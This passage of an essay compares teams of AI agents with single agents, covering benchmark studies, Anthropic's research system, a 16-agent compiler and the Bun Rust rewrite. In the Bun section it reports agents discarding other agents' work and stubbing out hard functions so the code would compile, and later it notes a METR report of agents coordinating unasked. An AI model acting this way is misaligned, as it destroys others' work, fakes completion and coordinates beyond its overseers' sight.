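The average change over all teams and tasks was −0.3 per cent, but this average combines large gains and large losses. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, one agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

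Larger teams also needed many more turns. One agent took about 7 per task on average, and Kim and colleagues' fitted formula predicts 157 for a team of ten. In their tests of teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to do worse than one agent when that agent already succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If so, better models would gradually remove the need for teams on today's tasks, though people would give those models harder ones. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. However, the statistical term for this effect was only suggestive under their stricter checks. Those checks did support a less surprising result, that teams do well on tasks where one agent does well.

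### Does the team help, or the extra tokens?

A team of agents may do better than a single agent just because it reads and writes more tokens. To find out whether the team's organisation matters, researchers have to give the single agent the same number of tokens as the team.

Kim and colleagues tried to match the budgets, but they describe the matching partly as equal numbers of steps and partly as equal numbers of tokens, and their results suggest that it was incomplete. Overall, teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as one agent (46.3 and 46.6 per cent), but they succeeded less than a third as often per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The losses in Minecraft are therefore hard to dispute, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens. The gain in financial analysis may be partly due to the extra tokens.

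*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents and teams under the same limit on reasoning tokens. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as a book's author, then the author's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. At 500 reasoning tokens, one agent averaged 39.0 per cent across four models and two sets of questions. Two agents that debated reached 38.0 per cent, a chain of agents that each took one step reached 37.6, and a team that worked on separate subtasks reached 34.2.

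One agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With a budget of 100 tokens, debating teams led by 37.0 to 29.0 per cent, but Tran and Kiela point out that 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. Even a budget enforced by the model's provider can be misleading, because Gemini models produced more visible reasoning when several agents shared a budget than when one agent had it all.

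Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer, C is everything one agent has read and worked out, and M is the message it writes for the next agent. I measures how much information C or M contains about Y. If an agent summarises a patient's file and leaves out an allergy, another agent that sees only the summary cannot recover the allergy, however well it reasons.

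The theorem limits what an ideal reader could do, but real models overlook things in long texts. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when a single agent has too much material to use well. The theorem also doesn't apply in the same way when each agent gathers evidence that the others never had, as in the financial tasks. Nor does it account for time. A team that uses as many tokens as one agent may still finish much sooner, which could justify a slightly worse answer.

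Other comparisons at similar budgets give similar results. *PACE* (2026), which re-analyses earlier experiments, finds that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than one agent on average across 18 comparisons with equal numbers of steps, though each comparison used only 20 tasks. It identifies one exception, in which two kinds of team scored 1.3 and 2.7 points higher than a majority vote among repeated answers from one model.

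Developers have reported much larger gains. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, gives parts of it to other agents and combines what they find. On the company's own test, this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The multi-agent system could look up different companies at the same time, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

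The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with 4 times for one agent, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a related web-search test, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. Anthropic says such teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". But a single agent might not have been able to use that many, because its context window would have filled up. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex searches by up to 90 per cent.

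Early versions wasted a lot of this effort. Some started 50 agents for a simple question. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one agent investigated the car industry's problems in 2021 while two others both studied the supply chains of 2025. The engineers had to teach the lead agent to give each of the others a goal, a format for its answer and clear limits on its task.

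Customers pay for the total number of tokens a team uses, so counting tokens per agent can make a large team look cheaper than it is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building software used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, but the total kept rising as teams grew.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In 2025, Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for agent teams because it had fewer parts that agents could work on separately. Eight months later, Carlini, one of its researchers, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. The result could compile the operating system Linux for three types of processor.

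The agents had no leader and no way to send each other messages directly. Each worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared version. To claim a task, an agent saved a file with the task's name. If another agent tried to claim the same task, the software made it choose a different one. Agents usually chose the most obvious problem, so without these files, identical agents would probably have kept choosing the same one.

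Tests allowed the agents to divide the work. Each agent worked on a different failing test, and a pass showed that the agent had succeeded. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent moved on to trying to compile a different open-source program.

This stopped working when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That was one large job, so all sixteen agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, which made them no more useful than one agent.

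Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler that he knew could compile the kernel. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler did the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, and further trials could narrow it down. If there were 1,000 suspect files and only one was faulty, halving the group each time would find it in about ten trials. This test made the work divisible, because the agents could now look for different faults in different files.

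The compiler still had serious faults. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who has led the development of several compilers. Lattner was generally impressed and compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might write.

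Carlini gives no time for one agent working alone, so the project does not show how much faster 16 agents were. The 16 agents wrote 140 million tokens, which a single agent at 100 tokens per second could write in 16 days, but that agent would also have had to wait for every test in turn.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The next case shows a clearer gain in speed. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

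One engineer supervised about 50 workflows, automated loops that gave tasks to agents and collected the results. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. The agents wrote 690 million tokens in total, which would take one agent 80 days of writing nonstop at 100 tokens per second. If one agent would have needed the same number of tokens, the team was at least seven times as fast, but far less than 64 times as fast.

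The job could be divided among agents because the old program's 1,448 files already specified what the new ones should do. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which produced a written guide for all the agents. Another document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tested the process on three files before starting the rest.

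One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Once the code was complete, the compiler found about 16,000 errors. The software sorted them by section and file and gave them to the agents, who then worked through the failing tests in the same way.

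The agents still got in each other's way. Two minutes into the full translation, some used commands that set aside or discarded changes to the whole shared folder, including other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents between four copies of the code. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He fixed this by changing the reviewers' instructions.

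Bun's tests made it possible to check the result. They were written in a different language from the program, so the same tests worked for both versions. They contained over a million checks, and the new version passed all of them on six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner accepted it.

Even so, users and developers later found 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust left it out of the finished product, so the list was incomplete. The two versions of the line looked almost the same, and the fault did not appear in the builds programmers use for testing.

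Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work, but nobody has tested this. The new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one. Anthropic has used it in its programming tool Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased version on his computer. His finding supports Sumner's account of how widely people already use the code, but it doesn't measure the code's quality.

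Both projects had an unusually good standard to measure their work against. Each agent could check its part without asking the others, and the tests already existed or were easy to collect. A team inventing a new kind of program would first have to agree on what the program should do.

### People are distributed too

The fair comparison for a team of agents is an organisation. Comparing a whole data centre with one brain would be misleading, because people rarely do large things alone. In an operating theatre, for example, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each do a different job.

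Organisations achieve a great deal at 10 bits per second. Writing lets one person inform thousands, including people not yet born. Specialisation means a surgeon doesn't need to know how to make a scalpel. Institutions such as contracts, professional exams and scientific journals let people rely on strangers' work without checking all of it.

Firms also use layers of managers to reduce the time coordination takes. In the 100-hour example, one coordinator spent 100 hours coordinating 1,000 agents. If each manager instead dealt with ten others, at six minutes each, three layers would take an hour apiece, and the whole task would take about 13 hours instead of 110. But each manager passes on a summary, and a detail that one leaves out never reaches the next. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests that developers study how firms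 grow, since size brings firms both savings and new costs.

Science works with much less central direction. Researchers publish results, and others choose what to check or build on. Carlini's agents coordinated in a similar way through shared code and tests. Large groups of research agents would need more than a shared folder, and *A Society of Researchers* (2026) draws on the sociology of science to design institutions for them.

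Copies of a model have some advantages over people in such an organisation. In an essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company could copy its best workers, along with skills that nobody has written down. It could even copy a whole team that already works well.

Shared training also helps copies understand each other. They use terms in the same way and tend to make the same assumptions, so instructions can be short. A developer may not always want them to work together so easily. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a test had coordinated on a large scale without anyone asking them to.

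The same similarity between copies makes a team less useful when it needs new ideas. A second copy lets the team do more work, but it has no knowledge that the first one lacks unless it reads something different. Because copies often make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Mieczkowski and colleagues add that models trained to be agreeable may confirm each other's wrong conclusions.

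Human organisations can also lose useful differences. In a 1991 simulation by the organisation theorist James March, organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted shared beliefs slowly, because members' ideas survived long enough for others to learn from them. Identical copies share nearly everything from the start, so they have few differing ideas to learn from one another.

Mixing different models is one possible remedy, but early results are modest. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web searches. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher. Many of the mixed teams included weaker models, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of diversity from the harm from weaker members.

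Developers can also give identical copies different information and different jobs. In the Bun project, the translator and its reviewers were the same model, but the reviewers did not see the reasoning behind the code. They caught several serious memory errors in code that had compiled successfully. A hospital does something similar when it asks for a second opinion from a doctor who has not heard the first.
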